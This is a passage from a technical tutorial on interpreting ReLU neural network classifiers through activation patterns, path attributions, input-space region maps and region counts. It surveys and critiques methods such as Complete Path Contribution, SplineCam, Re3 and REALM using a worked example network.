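In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) measured what share of the selected neurons had originally been off, using VGG-16 on 1,000 images and keeping 10% of the neurons. With a greedy pruning algorithm, the share was about 69%. They designed this algorithm to fail by making it remove only neurons that were on, so the result shows that the pruning goal permits irrelevant paths but is weak evidence of how often a sensible algorithm would pick them. For the method of Wang and others, with all gates starting at 1 as in the original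 work, the share was about 8%.

They also generated images that maximised the network's response through each selected path. Most of the pruning methods produced images with nothing recognisable from the input, but the method whose gates started at 1 was again the exception. So pruning can miss the neurons that carry the input's information, but the evidence against the original method is much weaker than one would think from the 69%.

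Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by the size of their contribution, meaning output times gradient, and keeping the highest-ranked ones. A neuron that is off scores zero, so it never ranks above one that contributes. The trace at (2, 1) already gives contributions of 4 for h2, 4 for g1 and 2 for h1. Keeping only two neurons would leave h2 and g1 and remove both routes through h1.

### Pathwise Explanation

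Lim and colleagues select neurons in a similar way but also give the selected part its own linear rule. They define a path as any connected set of hidden neurons. A one-way path has at most one neuron per layer, and a complete path has at least one in every layer. A path is activated when all its neurons are on.

A one-way complete path is a bundle of routes, one from each feature, plus the route from the bias of its first neuron. For a path with several neurons per layer, the rule is the sum over the one-way complete paths inside it. At (2, 1), the margin splits like this:

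```
path {h1, g1}:              2·x1 − 2·x2
path {h2, g1}:              2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2
biases of g1 and output:   −3
                            ---------------
total:                      4·x1 − 5
```

Each path's term depends only on the neurons in that path. The term for {h1, g1} is the same in four of the 12 activation regions, even though x2's full weight differs across them (−2, 0, −9 and −23). A path's term therefore applies to a wider range of inputs than the full rule does, but it accounts for only part of the margin.

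Their algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. It calculates each neuron's contribution to every class score and applies a softmax across the classes. It then keeps the neurons with the highest values for the target class, as long as those values exceed one divided by the number of classes. In the next layer down, it counts only contributions that pass through the neurons it has kept. The width setting limits how many neurons it keeps per layer, and the depth setting is the number of layers it goes through before it treats everything below as a single linear rule. These settings allow an explanation to cover a whole object in an image or only one part of it. For a picture of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears.

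The width can change the explanation. For class A at (2, 1), a width of 1 selects g1 and then h2, so x2 gets a weight of +2 and appears to support class A. With a width of 2, the path also includes h1, and the weight of x2 drops to zero. The first explanation is misleading as advice, since raising x2 never helps class A here and eventually produces class B.

Lim and colleagues see leaving out opposing routes as an advantage. In their own example, the input (1, 4) activates two paths with the rules −x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 + 4. Their sum is −2·x1 + 4, so x2 cancels as it does in the example network. They object that the sum conveys "mixed messages" and explain the positive class with the first path alone. With the remaining biases added, that path gives a score of 4, while the network's score is 3. The first path may reasonably explain what supported the class, but the opposing path was also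 active, and a reader should at least know its size.

Their experiments used two tests. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the order of their attributed importance, and a higher score is better. Deletion removes them from the full image in the same order, and a lower score is better. The full local rule in this table is gradient times input, and the last column gives the best result among all six methods they compared with theirs, including that one:

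| Network and test | Path rule | Full local rule | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.928 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18, insertion | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.762 |
| ResNet-18, deletion | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR10 network, insertion | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR10 network, deletion | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The path rule scored best on every insertion test but on none of the deletion tests. On CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images, its deletion score was clearly worse than the full rule's. These results are consistent with a method that selects supporting evidence, since insertion tests reward that. The two large networks also classified only ten ImageNet classes, so the results are weak evidence for preferring path rules in general.

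### Complete Path Contribution

Selecting neurons first and joining them up afterwards can miss strong routes through unremarkable neurons. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score the routes directly. They average each route's weight along the line from a baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does for a whole feature:

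```
score of a route = (feature value − baseline value)
                   · average over the line of the product of derivatives along the route
```

In a ReLU network, the product is the route's weight wherever the route is open and zero wherever it is closed. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), g1 is off for the first half of the line, and the four routes in the first table are open for the second half. Their scores are half of their contributions there:

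| | through h1 | through h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The column sums are the scores of the neurons h1 and h2, and the row sums are the integrated gradients of the features. The grand total is the rise in the margin from −1 to 3. Liu and colleagues call this property "hierarchical completeness", meaning that however someone divides the routes into groups, the group scores add up to the change in the output. The proof is short because they define a group's score as the sum of its routes' scores. They acknowledge that their formula for a single route is equivalent to the "influence paths" that Lu and others introduced in 2020. They add the guarantee for groups of any size and a search for the strongest routes.

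Because the total is a change from a baseline, the meaning of each score depends on the baseline. Starting from (3, 0.5), x1 falls on the way to (2, 1), so its two routes score −2 each instead of +2. Signs also flipped in some of their tests on images of the digit 3. Replacing a black baseline with a grey, white or average image mostly preserved the ranking of the top routes, but on a few images the grey and average baselines flipped nearly all the signs. In those cases, the activation of the neuron under study lay between its value at the black baseline and its value at the replacement.

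The search explores partial routes in order of the largest score that any completion could reach. Once a complete route scores higher than this bound for every remaining partial route, it must be the strongest one left. In a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, the search found the top 100,000 of about 1.5·10^28 routes in 11 minutes on a laptop, although memory use peaked at 80 GB. It has no guaranteed time limit for networks in general. Ranking the open routes for a single input is much easier, because without the averaging it becomes a standard longest-path problem with an efficient solution.

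For the main experiment, they trained a digit classifier with three layers of 128 neurons. One first-layer neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because its 16,384 onward routes included strong positive and negative ones that nearly cancelled. Across the first layer, the ratio of gross to net contribution was about three times as high for full routes as for single connections out of each neuron. Networks trained from three random seeds gave almost the same distribution. The ratio could not have fallen, since splitting a total more finely never reduces the sum of the absolute values, so the finding is the size of the increase.

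Liu and colleagues also conclude that computation is sparser at the level of routes. Less than 0.1% of the routes accounted for half of the output, compared with about 1% of the connections in a layer and close to 10% of its neurons. This is true as a share, but 0.1% of 1.6 billion routes is 1.6 million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons, so the neurons give a shorter explanation.

Grouping routes can shorten the list. In a model of the mouse retina with two layers of 16 channels, summing the routes through each pair of channels, one from each layer, gave 256 groups. At one moment of peak firing, three of these groups reproduced the cell's response pattern to the image with a correlation of 0.95.

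### Excitation pullbacks

All the methods so far treat a route through an inactive neuron as closed, even if the neuron's pre-activation z is barely below zero. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses soft gates instead. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces each neuron's state of 0 or 1 with sigmoid(z/0.3). The result, called an excitation pullback, is still a sum over routes, but every route is partly open.

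The first version of the paper justified soft gates by hypothesizing that, during training, the network settles on a stable set of routes for each input, and that the hard states at any one time are a noisy reading of that set. A later revision gives a simpler reason: a soft gate approximates how often the neuron would be on for nearby inputs.

At (2, 1), the soft gates are about 0.97 for h1, nearly 1 for h2 and g1, and 0.03 for h3 and g2. Adding up all 12 routes gives a weight of 4.16 for x1 and −0.52 for x2. Judging by the negative weight for x2, nearby closed routes, which the exact rule leaves out, would make x2 count against class A.

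It is only a hint, because these weights are not the rule at any input and depend on the scale of each neuron. Multiplying the incoming weights of h3 and g2 by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's scores, but it shuts their soft gates almost completely and changes the weight of x2 from −0.52 to +0.07. Batch normalisation limits this problem by keeping pre-activations on similar scales, and Satkiewicz and colleagues credit it with letting one temperature work across a whole network.

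The first version offered only visual evidence, which is weak support for a claim about training. On three pretrained image classifiers, excitation pullbacks produced clearer, more class-specific pictures than ordinary gradients, although this was harder to achieve with newer weights for one of the networks. The revision added measurements on 1,000 images and three networks, one of them a transformer. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved the average score in 46 of 60 comparisons. That makes soft gates a promising way to draw attribution maps for large image models, but they are less useful for a trace because its numbers should reproduce the classifier's score.

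### Exactness, length and cost

| Method | What the numbers add up to | Length | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open routes | The margin, with biases | Features times active neurons in each layer | Grows with the number of routes |
| Neurons ranked by contribution | Only part of the margin after selection | As many neurons as the reader wants | One forward and one backward pass |
| Pathwise Explanation | The selected path's share of the score | One weight per feature, plus the selected neurons | One forward pass and a gradient per layer |
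| Complete Path Contribution | The change from a baseline, if all routes are included | As many routes as the reader wants | Dozens of gradients, plus the search |
| Excitation pullback | Neither the score nor a change in it | One weight per feature | One forward and one modified backward pass |

For a small classifier, a partial split is often enough. The trace already lists how much the margin changes per unit of each first-layer neuron's output. Multiplying this by the neuron's weight on a feature gives the sum of all the feature's routes through that neuron. For x2 at (2, 1), the sums are 2·(−1) = −2 through h1 and 2·1 = 2 through h2, so the two contributions cancel.

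In the spam classifier, the same split turns one feature's weight into at most 16 numbers instead of 512. It can still miss cancellation between routes through the second layer. At (2, 1.6), where all five neurons are on, x1's weight through h2 is −1, the sum of +2 through g1 and −3 through g2. If a first-layer neuron has a strong output but a suspiciously small effect, the next step is to list its routes through the second layer.

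## Drawing the trace

A trace is a table of numbers, and even for a few dozen neurons it takes some effort to read. Four kinds of picture cover most of what people want from it:

| Question | Picture |
|---|---|
| Which neurons were on, and what feeds them? | Network diagram with the active neurons lit |
| What raised or lowered the margin, and through which neurons? | Flow diagram |
| How far is the input from another rule or another class? | Map of the input space |
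| Do several inputs switch on the same neurons? | Strip of on and off cells |

### The network diagram

The drawing for (2, 1) has four columns: the features x1 and x2, the neurons h1 to h3, the neurons g1 and g2, and the classes A and B. The circles for h1, h2 and g1 are filled in, and those for h3 and g2 are hollow. The pre-activations written beside h1, h2, h3, g1 and g2 are 1, 2, −1, 2 and −1. Eight of the network's 16 connections are solid lines: those from both features to h1 and h2, from h1 and h2 to g1, and from g1 to both classes. The other eight are grey.

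The grey half is worth keeping because the links into an inactive neuron show why it is off. For example, the link from h1 to g2 carries the −2 that keeps g2 off. A drawing of only the active neurons would leave out g2 and this second effect of h1. For the input (0, 0), it would contain no hidden neurons, even though the network chooses class B because g1 is off.

Network diagrams quickly become unreadable as connections are added. The 16-8-4 spam classifier has 1,080, so a diagram of it can show the neurons' states but not every connection.

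### The flow diagram and its link widths

In a flow diagram, or Sankey diagram, each link is a band whose width represents an amount. The main decision is which amount to use. Barua and colleagues draw theirs with Re3 and set the width to the absolute value of the link's weight times its input, which drops the sign.

A better amount is the link's contribution to the margin. Multiply the weight by the input, as before, and then by the change in the margin per unit of the receiving neuron's output, which the trace already lists. The width is the size of the result and the colour is its sign, for example blue for links that favour A and red for links that favour B. At (2, 1), the two rules give:

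| Link | Re3 width | Signed contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 | 2 | +4 |
| x2 → h1 | 1 | −2 |
| x1 → h2 | 2 | +4 |
| x2 → h2 | 1 | +2 |
| bias → h2 | no link | −2 |
| h1 → g1 | 1 | +2 |
| h2 → g1 | 2 | +4 |
| bias → g1 | no link | −2 |
| g1 → output | 2 (to the score of A) | +4 (to the margin) |
| bias → output | no link | −1 |

Under Re3's rule, x2 has two equal links, so a reader would conclude that it supports the decision about half as much as x1 does. In the signed version, one of these links is blue and the other is red, and they have the same width, so the reader can see that they cancel.

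The signed values entering each neuron also sum to the value it passes on. h1 receives 4 − 2 and passes on 2, h2 receives 4 + 2 − 2 and passes on 4, and g1 receives 2 + 4 − 2 and passes on 4. The output bias then brings the total to the margin of 3. Readers expect whatever enters a node in a Sankey diagram to leave it, but with Re3's widths, 3 units enter h1 and 1 leaves.

Re3's widths also depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. Scaling h1 up by a factor of 10, as before, widens its two incoming links to 20 and 10, while the signed contributions stay at +4 and −2.

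A signed link can still hide cancellation between routes further on, but the links out of the receiving neuron then show the opposing parts.

### Re3's diagrams for one flower

Barua and colleagues drew flow diagrams for the fifth flower in their Iris test set, which the networks classified as virginica. In the network with layers of 8 and 4 neurons, petal width fed mainly into first-layer neurons 2, 3 and 8, while petal length and sepal length fed mainly into neurons 3 and 6. Neurons 2, 3 and 8 passed their signals to neuron 1 of the second layer, which supplied most of the virginica score. Neuron 6 had a wide link from petal length but contributed little beyond the first layer, so a wide link into a neuron doesn't show that the feature reached the output through it.

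In the 16-8-4 network, the widest links from petal width went to first-layer neurons 6, 8, 12, 14, 15 and 16. For petal length, the paper lists neurons 12, 14, 16 and 19, but the layer has only 16 neurons, so at least the 19 must be a mistake. Barua and colleagues name neurons 14, 15 and 16 as the detectors of petal size. These fed neurons 1 and 4 in the second layer, and a single neuron in the third layer carried most of the weight for virginica.

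They conclude that early layers gather basic measurements, middle layers blend them into "more complex size and shape channels", and the last layer narrows them down to a single pathway. The diagrams are weak evidence for this, because in a fully connected network the first layer receives the raw measurements and every later layer blends what comes before it, regardless of training. The diagrams do show the narrowing at the end, but only for one flower, and the link widths don't show which links lowered the virginica score. Redrawing the diagrams with signed contributions would take little extra work, since Re3 already stores the weights and states.

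### A map of the input space

With two features, the regions, the decision boundary and the input all fit on one flat map. For the example network, a window from −1 to 3 for x1 and from −1 to 2 for x2 contains part of all 12 activation regions. To draw the map, join the points in each row with straight lines:

| Border | Equations, piece by piece | Points to join | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 = x2 | (−1, −1), (2, 2) | on below |
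| h2 | x1 + x2 = 1 | (−1, 2), (2, −1) | on above |
| h3 | 2·x2 − x1 = 1 | (−1, 0), (3, 2) | on above |
| g1 | x1 − x2 = 1; x1 = 1; x1 = x2 | (0, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | on to the right |
| g2 | 2·x2 − x1 = 2; x2 = 1; 3·x2 − x1 = 2 | (−1, 0.5), (0, 1), (1, 1), (3, 1.67) | on above |
| Decision boundary | 2·x1 − 2·x2 = 3; 4·x1 = 5; 9·x2 − 7·x1 = 1; 23·x2 − 14·x1 = 8 | (0.5, −1), (1.25, −0.25), (1.25, 1.08), (1.4, 1.2), (2.71, 2) | A to the right |

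The drawing uses thin lines for the first layer, a second colour for g1 and g2, and a thick line for the decision boundary. A dot marks (2, 1), and shading covers its region, which has the corners (1, 0), (2, −1), (3, −1), (3, 1.67) and (1, 1) in this window. Both axes need the same scale, or the drawing will distort distances. A straight line from the dot to (1.749, 1.412) shows the shortest path to class B, which crosses the borders of g2 and h3.

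From (1, 1) to (2, 2), the borders of g1 and h1 coincide because both neurons switch there. Dashing one line keeps both visible. Such overlaps occur because the weights are round numbers, and almost any small change to the weights removes them.

The finished map should have 12 regions and 16 borders between them, so each region has about 2.7 neighbours on average. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for practically all weights this average is at most twice the number of features, however deep or wide the network is. A two-feature map with an average above 4 therefore probably contains a drawing error.

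The six regions where g1 and g2 are both off form one linear region, so they should share one fill colour. Sudjianto and colleagues write each region's activation pattern inside it. This makes the map easy to connect to a trace, but small regions have no room for a label. In one quadrant of their toy network's map, only five of the 11 regions were large enough for one.

### Computing the map layer by layer

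In a blog article, the trading firm Jane Street describes a simple way to compute such a map. The method starts with the whole plane as one region. For each region, it writes the next layer's pre-activations as linear formulas, goes through every combination of on and off states for that layer's neurons, and checks whether any point in the region satisfies the resulting inequalities. Each combination that passes defines a region for the next layer to divide.

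For the example network, the first layer requires 8 checks, of which 7 succeed. The second layer has 4 combinations in each of the 7 regions, so it requires 28 checks, of which 12 succeed. Each neuron added to a layer doubles the number of combinations to check per region. Jane Street's network has eight neurons per layer, so it has 256 combinations per region, although eight lines can divide the plane into at most 37 pieces. With 16 neurons per layer, there would be 65,536.

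The article's maps also show second-layer lines that stop at a first-layer border instead of bending there. The article explains that if all first-layer neurons are off in a region and the second layer's biases are −1, no second-layer neuron can switch on in that region. The same happens in the example network to the left of x1 = x2 and below the other two first-layer lines. Jane Street drew its maps with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.02, because small ReLU networks often got stuck in training. An "off" neuron in those maps therefore still passes on a small negative value.

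A cruder method is to evaluate the network on a grid of points and draw a line wherever a neuron's state changes. *GINN* (Darlow and Storkey, 2018) drew borders by detecting such switches in a network with three layers of 16 neurons, which predicted whether a pixel in a picture of a bottle was black or white from its position. Blue, red and green lines mark the borders of the first, second and third layers, and the background shows the prediction. A grid is easy to program for any network, but it can miss a region smaller than the spacing between its points.

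The accompanying web demo can show only one neuron's border. Darlow's blog post of the same name (2018) recommends this for seeing where a third-layer border bends at borders from earlier layers. The demo also shows the map changing during training. Two third-layer neurons ended up with almost the same border, and late in training another kept switching between two very different borders without affecting the loss. So a border close to the input doesn't mean that the neuron matters to the output there.

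SplineCam avoids checking every combination of states. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, start with a polygon and treat the first layer's borders as lines across it. The algorithm then:

1. computes all the points where the lines cross one another or the polygon's edge;
2. sorts the points along each line and connects neighbours, which gives a network of short edges;
3. finds the smallest closed loops of edges, each of which encloses one region;
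4. computes the linear formula for each region, draws the next layer's lines inside it, and repeats.

With n lines, the algorithm handles at most about n² crossings and regions, instead of 2^n combinations. Finally, it draws the decision boundary the same way, as one more line inside each region. For a single layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs, it found about 132,000 regions of a two-dimensional slice in 134 seconds. For VGG-16, a large image classifier, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. The geometry is exact up to rounding, but Humayun and colleagues replaced a max-pooling layer in VGG-16 with average pooling for simplicity, so the VGG-16 map describes the modified network.

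Other programs make different trade-offs. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, divides the edges between regions instead of the regions themselves, which avoids repeated work. *Regioncam* handles only one or two inputs and writes the map as a vector graphic, so it suits a network like the example. The other two newer tools also work with more features:

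- *Relucent*, the package from Gaines and Bi, starts with the region of one input and moves from neighbour to neighbour. It can also return only the non-redundant borders around that input. An earlier description of *Relucent* explains that it never computes the regions' corners, which speeds up the search when there are many features. Larger networks need a licence for the solver it uses.
- Mylius-Kroken's *parx* (2026), which is still alpha software, offers both an exact search and a faster scan of sample points that may miss regions. For a small classifier the exact search is the better choice, since nothing on the map would reveal a missing region.

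### Slices through many features

A classifier with 57 features has no flat map, but a flat slice through its input space does. Choose a starting input p and two directions u and v, and describe every point on the slice by two numbers, s and t:

```
x = p + s·u + t·v

weights for s and t:   W_1·u and W_1·v
bias:                  W_1·p + b_1
```

Replacing the first layer's weights and bias with these gives a two-input network that any of the programs above can draw. If u and v have length one and are at right angles, distances on the map equal distances in the feature space. The slice can vary two features and fix the rest at the traced input's values, or it can pass through three inputs, as *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) does with three training images in its SplineCam pictures.

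A slice shows only the regions it crosses. In the example network, a slice is a line instead of a plane. The line x1 = 2 passes through (2, 1) and crosses only five of the 12 regions. The nearest class B input on this line is 0.565 away, compared with 0.483 in the full input space. The decision boundary can look farther away in a slice than it is, but never closer, so a slice with no boundary near the input is weak evidence that the decision is secure.

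Humayun and colleagues found that region statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices through the same point, and suggest that one slice may be enough to describe how finely a network divides that part of the input space. This may be true for averages, but a single decision depends on particular borders, and any one slice can miss them. The spam classifier's features form 1,596 pairs, and slices along those pairs are only a small part of all possible slices.

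Neurons can also be missing from a map. In one of Humayun and colleagues' networks, all ten first-layer neurons had a border inside the drawn area, but only four of the ten in the last hidden layer did. The other six each stayed either on or off across the whole map. A neuron without a border may be on throughout and contribute to every score, so the map should show its state.

Mapping every region, rather than a slice, is rarely feasible. Gaines and Bi stopped their search of a house-price network with eight features and 128 neurons after 8 million regions. For more than a few features, it is more practical to graph only the input's region and its neighbours. Each region is a dot, and a line connects the input's region to each neighbour, labelled with the neuron that switches and the input's distance to the border. The input (2, 1) has three neighbouring regions: one across g2 at a distance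 of 0.316, one across g1 at 1, and one across h2 at 1.414. The graph includes neighbours that a badly chosen slice could miss, but it doesn't show regions farther away.

### The strip

A strip has one row per input and one cell per neuron, with a gap between layers. Here a filled cell means on:

```
              h1 h2 h3   g1 g2    margin   class
(2, 1)        ■  ■  □    ■  □      3.0      A
(1.1, 1)      ■  ■  □    ■  □     −0.6      B
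(2, 1.4)      ■  ■  □    ■  ■      2.4      A
(2, 1.6)      ■  ■  ■    ■  ■     −0.8      B
(0, 0)        □  □  □    □  □     −1.0      B
```

The strip gives inactive neurons as much space as active ones, and its width depends on the number of neurons, not the number of features. The spam classifier needs 28 cells per e-mail, so hundreds of e-mails fit on a page. The margin column is needed because inputs with identical cells, such as the first two rows, can get different classes.

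## Comparing traces across many inputs

The strip makes it easy to see whether a few inputs switch on the same neurons, but with thousands of inputs it is easier to count how many share each pattern. The tracing loop runs on every input in a dataset and adds each result to a table with one row per pattern. The table shows whether the rule traced for one input applies to many others or only to that one.

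### A table of patterns

Ten inputs have come up in the calculations so far: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1.1, 1), (1.2, 0.5), (2, 1.4), (2, 1.6), (0, 0), (0.3, 0.9), (0.6, −0.6) and (1, −1). Together they give this table:

| h1, h2, h3 | g1, g2 | Inputs | Predicted A | Predicted B | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4·x1 − 5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 3 |
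| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7·x1 − 9·x2 + 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14·x1 − 23·x2 + 8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The input (2, 1) shares its rule with three other inputs, so its trace describes the most common case in the table. No other input shares the rule of (2, 1.6). The last two rows have different patterns but the same rule, so the table contains six patterns and five rules. Merging rows with identical rules loses nothing and is worth doing before calling an input unusual.

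A pattern that appears for only one input might still be common in a larger dataset. To estimate how often new inputs will have unseen patterns, we can set aside each input in turn and look for its pattern among the rest. For four of the ten inputs, the pattern is missing from the rest. If the ten inputs were a random sample, we would expect about 40% of new inputs to have a pattern that isn't in the table.

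### Class purity

A region's purity is the share of its inputs that belong to its most common class, and it can be computed from predicted or true classes. With predicted classes, the first row has a purity of 50% because the decision boundary runs through the region, so the rule has to separate the two classes there. If all inputs in a region get the same prediction, the pattern alone is enough to predict the class for this dataset. With true classes, low purity means that the region contains a mix of classes, but the rule may still separate them correctly.

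Barua and colleagues label a region with a class if at least 70% of its inputs belong to that class. When the 30 test flowers from the Iris data were run through the two-layer network, the region with the most flowers was 90% virginica, and the second largest was 83% versicolor. In the three-layer network, one region held eight flowers, all setosa, while another held five and was only 60% pure. One flower changes the purity of a region that small by 20 percentage points. A region with a single input is always 100% pure, so average purity tends to rise as a network splits the data into smaller groups, even if its predictions don't improve.

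### Neurons that never switch

The columns of the table show how often each neuron is on. Over the ten inputs, h1 and g1 are on eight times, h2 seven times, and h3 and g2 twice. If only k neurons switch between on and off across a dataset, the inputs can produce at most 2^k patterns, however many neurons the network has.

On the four inputs in the first row, h1, h2 and g1 are always on, and h3 and g2 are always off. Removing h3 and g2 leaves all four predictions unchanged, but it would change the class of (2, 1.6) from B to A, because the margin there would be 4·2 − 5 = 3. "Always off" describes a neuron's behavior on a particular dataset, so the label should include the number of inputs.

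Two neurons can also look redundant because they are on for the same inputs in a sample. Here, h1 and g1 have the same state for every sampled input, but at (0.5, 0), which is outside the sample, h1 is on and g1 is off.

How often a neuron is on doesn't show how much it matters. In the one-layer Iris network of Barua and colleagues, all eight neurons could switch on, but usually only one or two ranked among the top contributors noticeably more often than the others. A useful summary therefore lists each neuron's average absolute contribution next to how often it is on.

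### Re3's region counts

Barua and colleagues counted the regions that contained training data for each of their networks:

| Dataset | Training inputs | 1 layer, 8 neurons | 2 layers, 12 neurons | 3 layers, 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 168 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone sensors | about 25,600 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | about 202,900 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
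| Spambase | about 3,700 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

The counts rise with depth, but the deeper networks also have more neurons, so these figures don't isolate the effect of depth. The same is true of the region sizes for Iris. A fair test would compare the three-layer network with a single layer of 28 neurons.

Barua and colleagues also conclude that data complexity affects the counts more than architecture does. This is hard to reconcile with the diabetes survey, where the count grew a hundredfold when only the network changed. Dataset size also limits the counts, just as it limits the number of leaves in a RENTT tree.

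The test data show how well a table of training patterns covers new inputs. For the 28-neuron networks, the results were:

| Dataset | Test inputs | Test regions | Not seen in training | Share of inputs in fullest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 30 | 11 | 2 | 26.67% |
| Wheat seeds | 42 | 25 | 8 | 16.67% |
| Phone sensors | about 6,400 | 722 | 86 | 3.81% |
| Diabetes survey | about 50,700 | 1,035 | 77 | 5.42% |
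| Spambase | about 920 | 507 | 235 | 4.35% |

On Spambase, 235 of the 507 test regions never appeared in training. Each contains at least one e-mail, so at least a quarter of the test e-mails had a new pattern. The fullest region held only about 40 e-mails, so most traces in this network describe a rule that few other e-mails share. In the diabetes survey, the 77 new regions could contain as few as 77 of the 50,700 people.

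Barua and colleagues treat the overlap between training and test regions as a sign of how well a network generalises. Much of the difference in overlap between the diabetes survey and Spambase probably comes from the amount of data, since the survey has about 139 training inputs per region and Spambase has fewer than two. The network may also correctly classify an e-mail in a region that contained no training inputs. Comparing accuracy in familiar and new regions would test generalisation more directly.

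On raw MNIST pixels, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, which they called nearly one region per image. They don't give the number of images alongside these counts. MNIST has 70,000 images, so the description fits only if they counted regions for about 10,000, the size of its standard test set. These networks must also have been larger than the smaller ones in the table, because producing 9,921 patterns requires at least 14 neurons.

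A count this close to the number of images is limited by the dataset, so more images would probably reveal more regions. Replacing the pixels with 128 convolutional features reduced the count to between 3,227 and 6,623. On Fashion-MNIST, the same replacement raised the one-layer network's count from 4,220 to 6,523, so learned features don't always reduce the number of distinct patterns.

### Few patterns overall, but one for each image

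These results seem to conflict with the finding of Hanin and Rolnick that ReLU networks have surprisingly few activation patterns. Their comparison is with the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. For N neurons and d features, they expect a network with random weights to have at most about

N^d / d!

regions over the whole input space, if N is much larger than d. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also prove a bound of the same form on the average number of regions per unit of volume, under conditions on the gradients and biases.

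They tested this on a network with three layers of 32 neurons, which they trained to memorise random labels for points in a plane. The formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and the actual count stayed within a small multiple of that throughout training. The example network has 12 regions, and the formula gives 5²/2 = 12.5, though five neurons are too few for the close match to be strong evidence for the formula.

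With more features, the bound on the number of regions soon exceeds the size of any ordinary dataset. For 28 neurons and the four Iris features, the formula gives about 25,600 regions, but the training set has only 120 flowers. Spambase has 57 features, more than the network has neurons, so the bound is 2^28, the number of conceivable patterns. The bound therefore doesn't rule out every e-mail having its own pattern.

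The counting methods also differ. Hanin and Rolnick count all the regions along a line or across a plane through the input space, while Re3 counts only regions that contain data. A plane through two MNIST images can cross relatively few regions even if nearly all of 10,000 images scattered across 784 dimensions land in different regions.

### Merging regions with similar rules

Inputs with different activation patterns can still be classified by much the same rule. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 neurons on a FICO credit dataset. The roughly 7,900 training cases fell into 7,423 regions, and 98.2% of these regions contained only one class. Yet after they merged similar regions, they needed only a single logistic regression, which is one linear rule followed by a softmax.

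Their merging method has five steps:

1. Compute each region's rule and the average position of its training inputs.
2. Link each region to its nearest neighbours by average position.
3. Repeatedly merge linked regions whose weights and biases are most alike.
4. Add any group with too few inputs, for example under 30, to its nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear model to the data in each group.

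The table compares the merged models' test results with those of the original networks, with each result averaged over 100 runs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Merged model | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Artificial circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
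| Boston house prices | squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging reduced accuracy most on the two artificial datasets, which have strongly curved patterns. In a separate study of home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues reduced a ten-neuron network's 62 regions to three groups, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. One group held 85% of the loans, with defaults and non-defaults mixed. Of the other two, one held mostly defaults and the other mostly repaid loans. The original network still computes each loan's activation pattern, and a lookup table then selects one of the three new rules.

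The AUC measures how well the new rules predict defaults, but not how often they agree with the network. Step 5 fits the rules to the actual outcomes, so a merged model can score higher because it departs from the network. Merging can change a decision in the example network, where averaging the rules in the first and third rows of the pattern table gives 5.5·x1 − 4.5·x2 − 2. At (1.2, 0.5), this merged rule gives a margin of 2.35 and class A, while the network gives a margin of −0.2 and class B. Anyone using merged rules to explain a network should therefore also report how often the two agree.

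### REALM

Another option is to group the patterns instead of the rules, as Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, do. Their method builds a small set of linear models in three stages:

1. Train a deep "teacher" network, then train a "student" with one wide hidden layer to reproduce its outputs. The student has 256 hidden neurons for tables and 512 for images.
2. Record the student's patterns and cluster them into a chosen number of groups, called regimes. The distance between a pattern and a regime's centre is the average squared difference over all neurons, with extra weight on neurons that are on.
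3. Fit a linear model to each regime. The prediction is a weighted average of these models, in which the closest regimes usually get nearly all the weight.

A separate linear classifier, the "explanatory gate", learns to predict an input's regime from its features. Its weights show which features tend to place an input in one regime rather than another.

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. For the first two rows, the measure is the root mean squared error, so lower is better. The last column gives an ordinary linear or logistic model:

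| Dataset | Regimes | Teacher | Student | REALM | One linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 50 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 |
| California house prices (error) | 150 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| Forest cover (AUC) | 30 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 |

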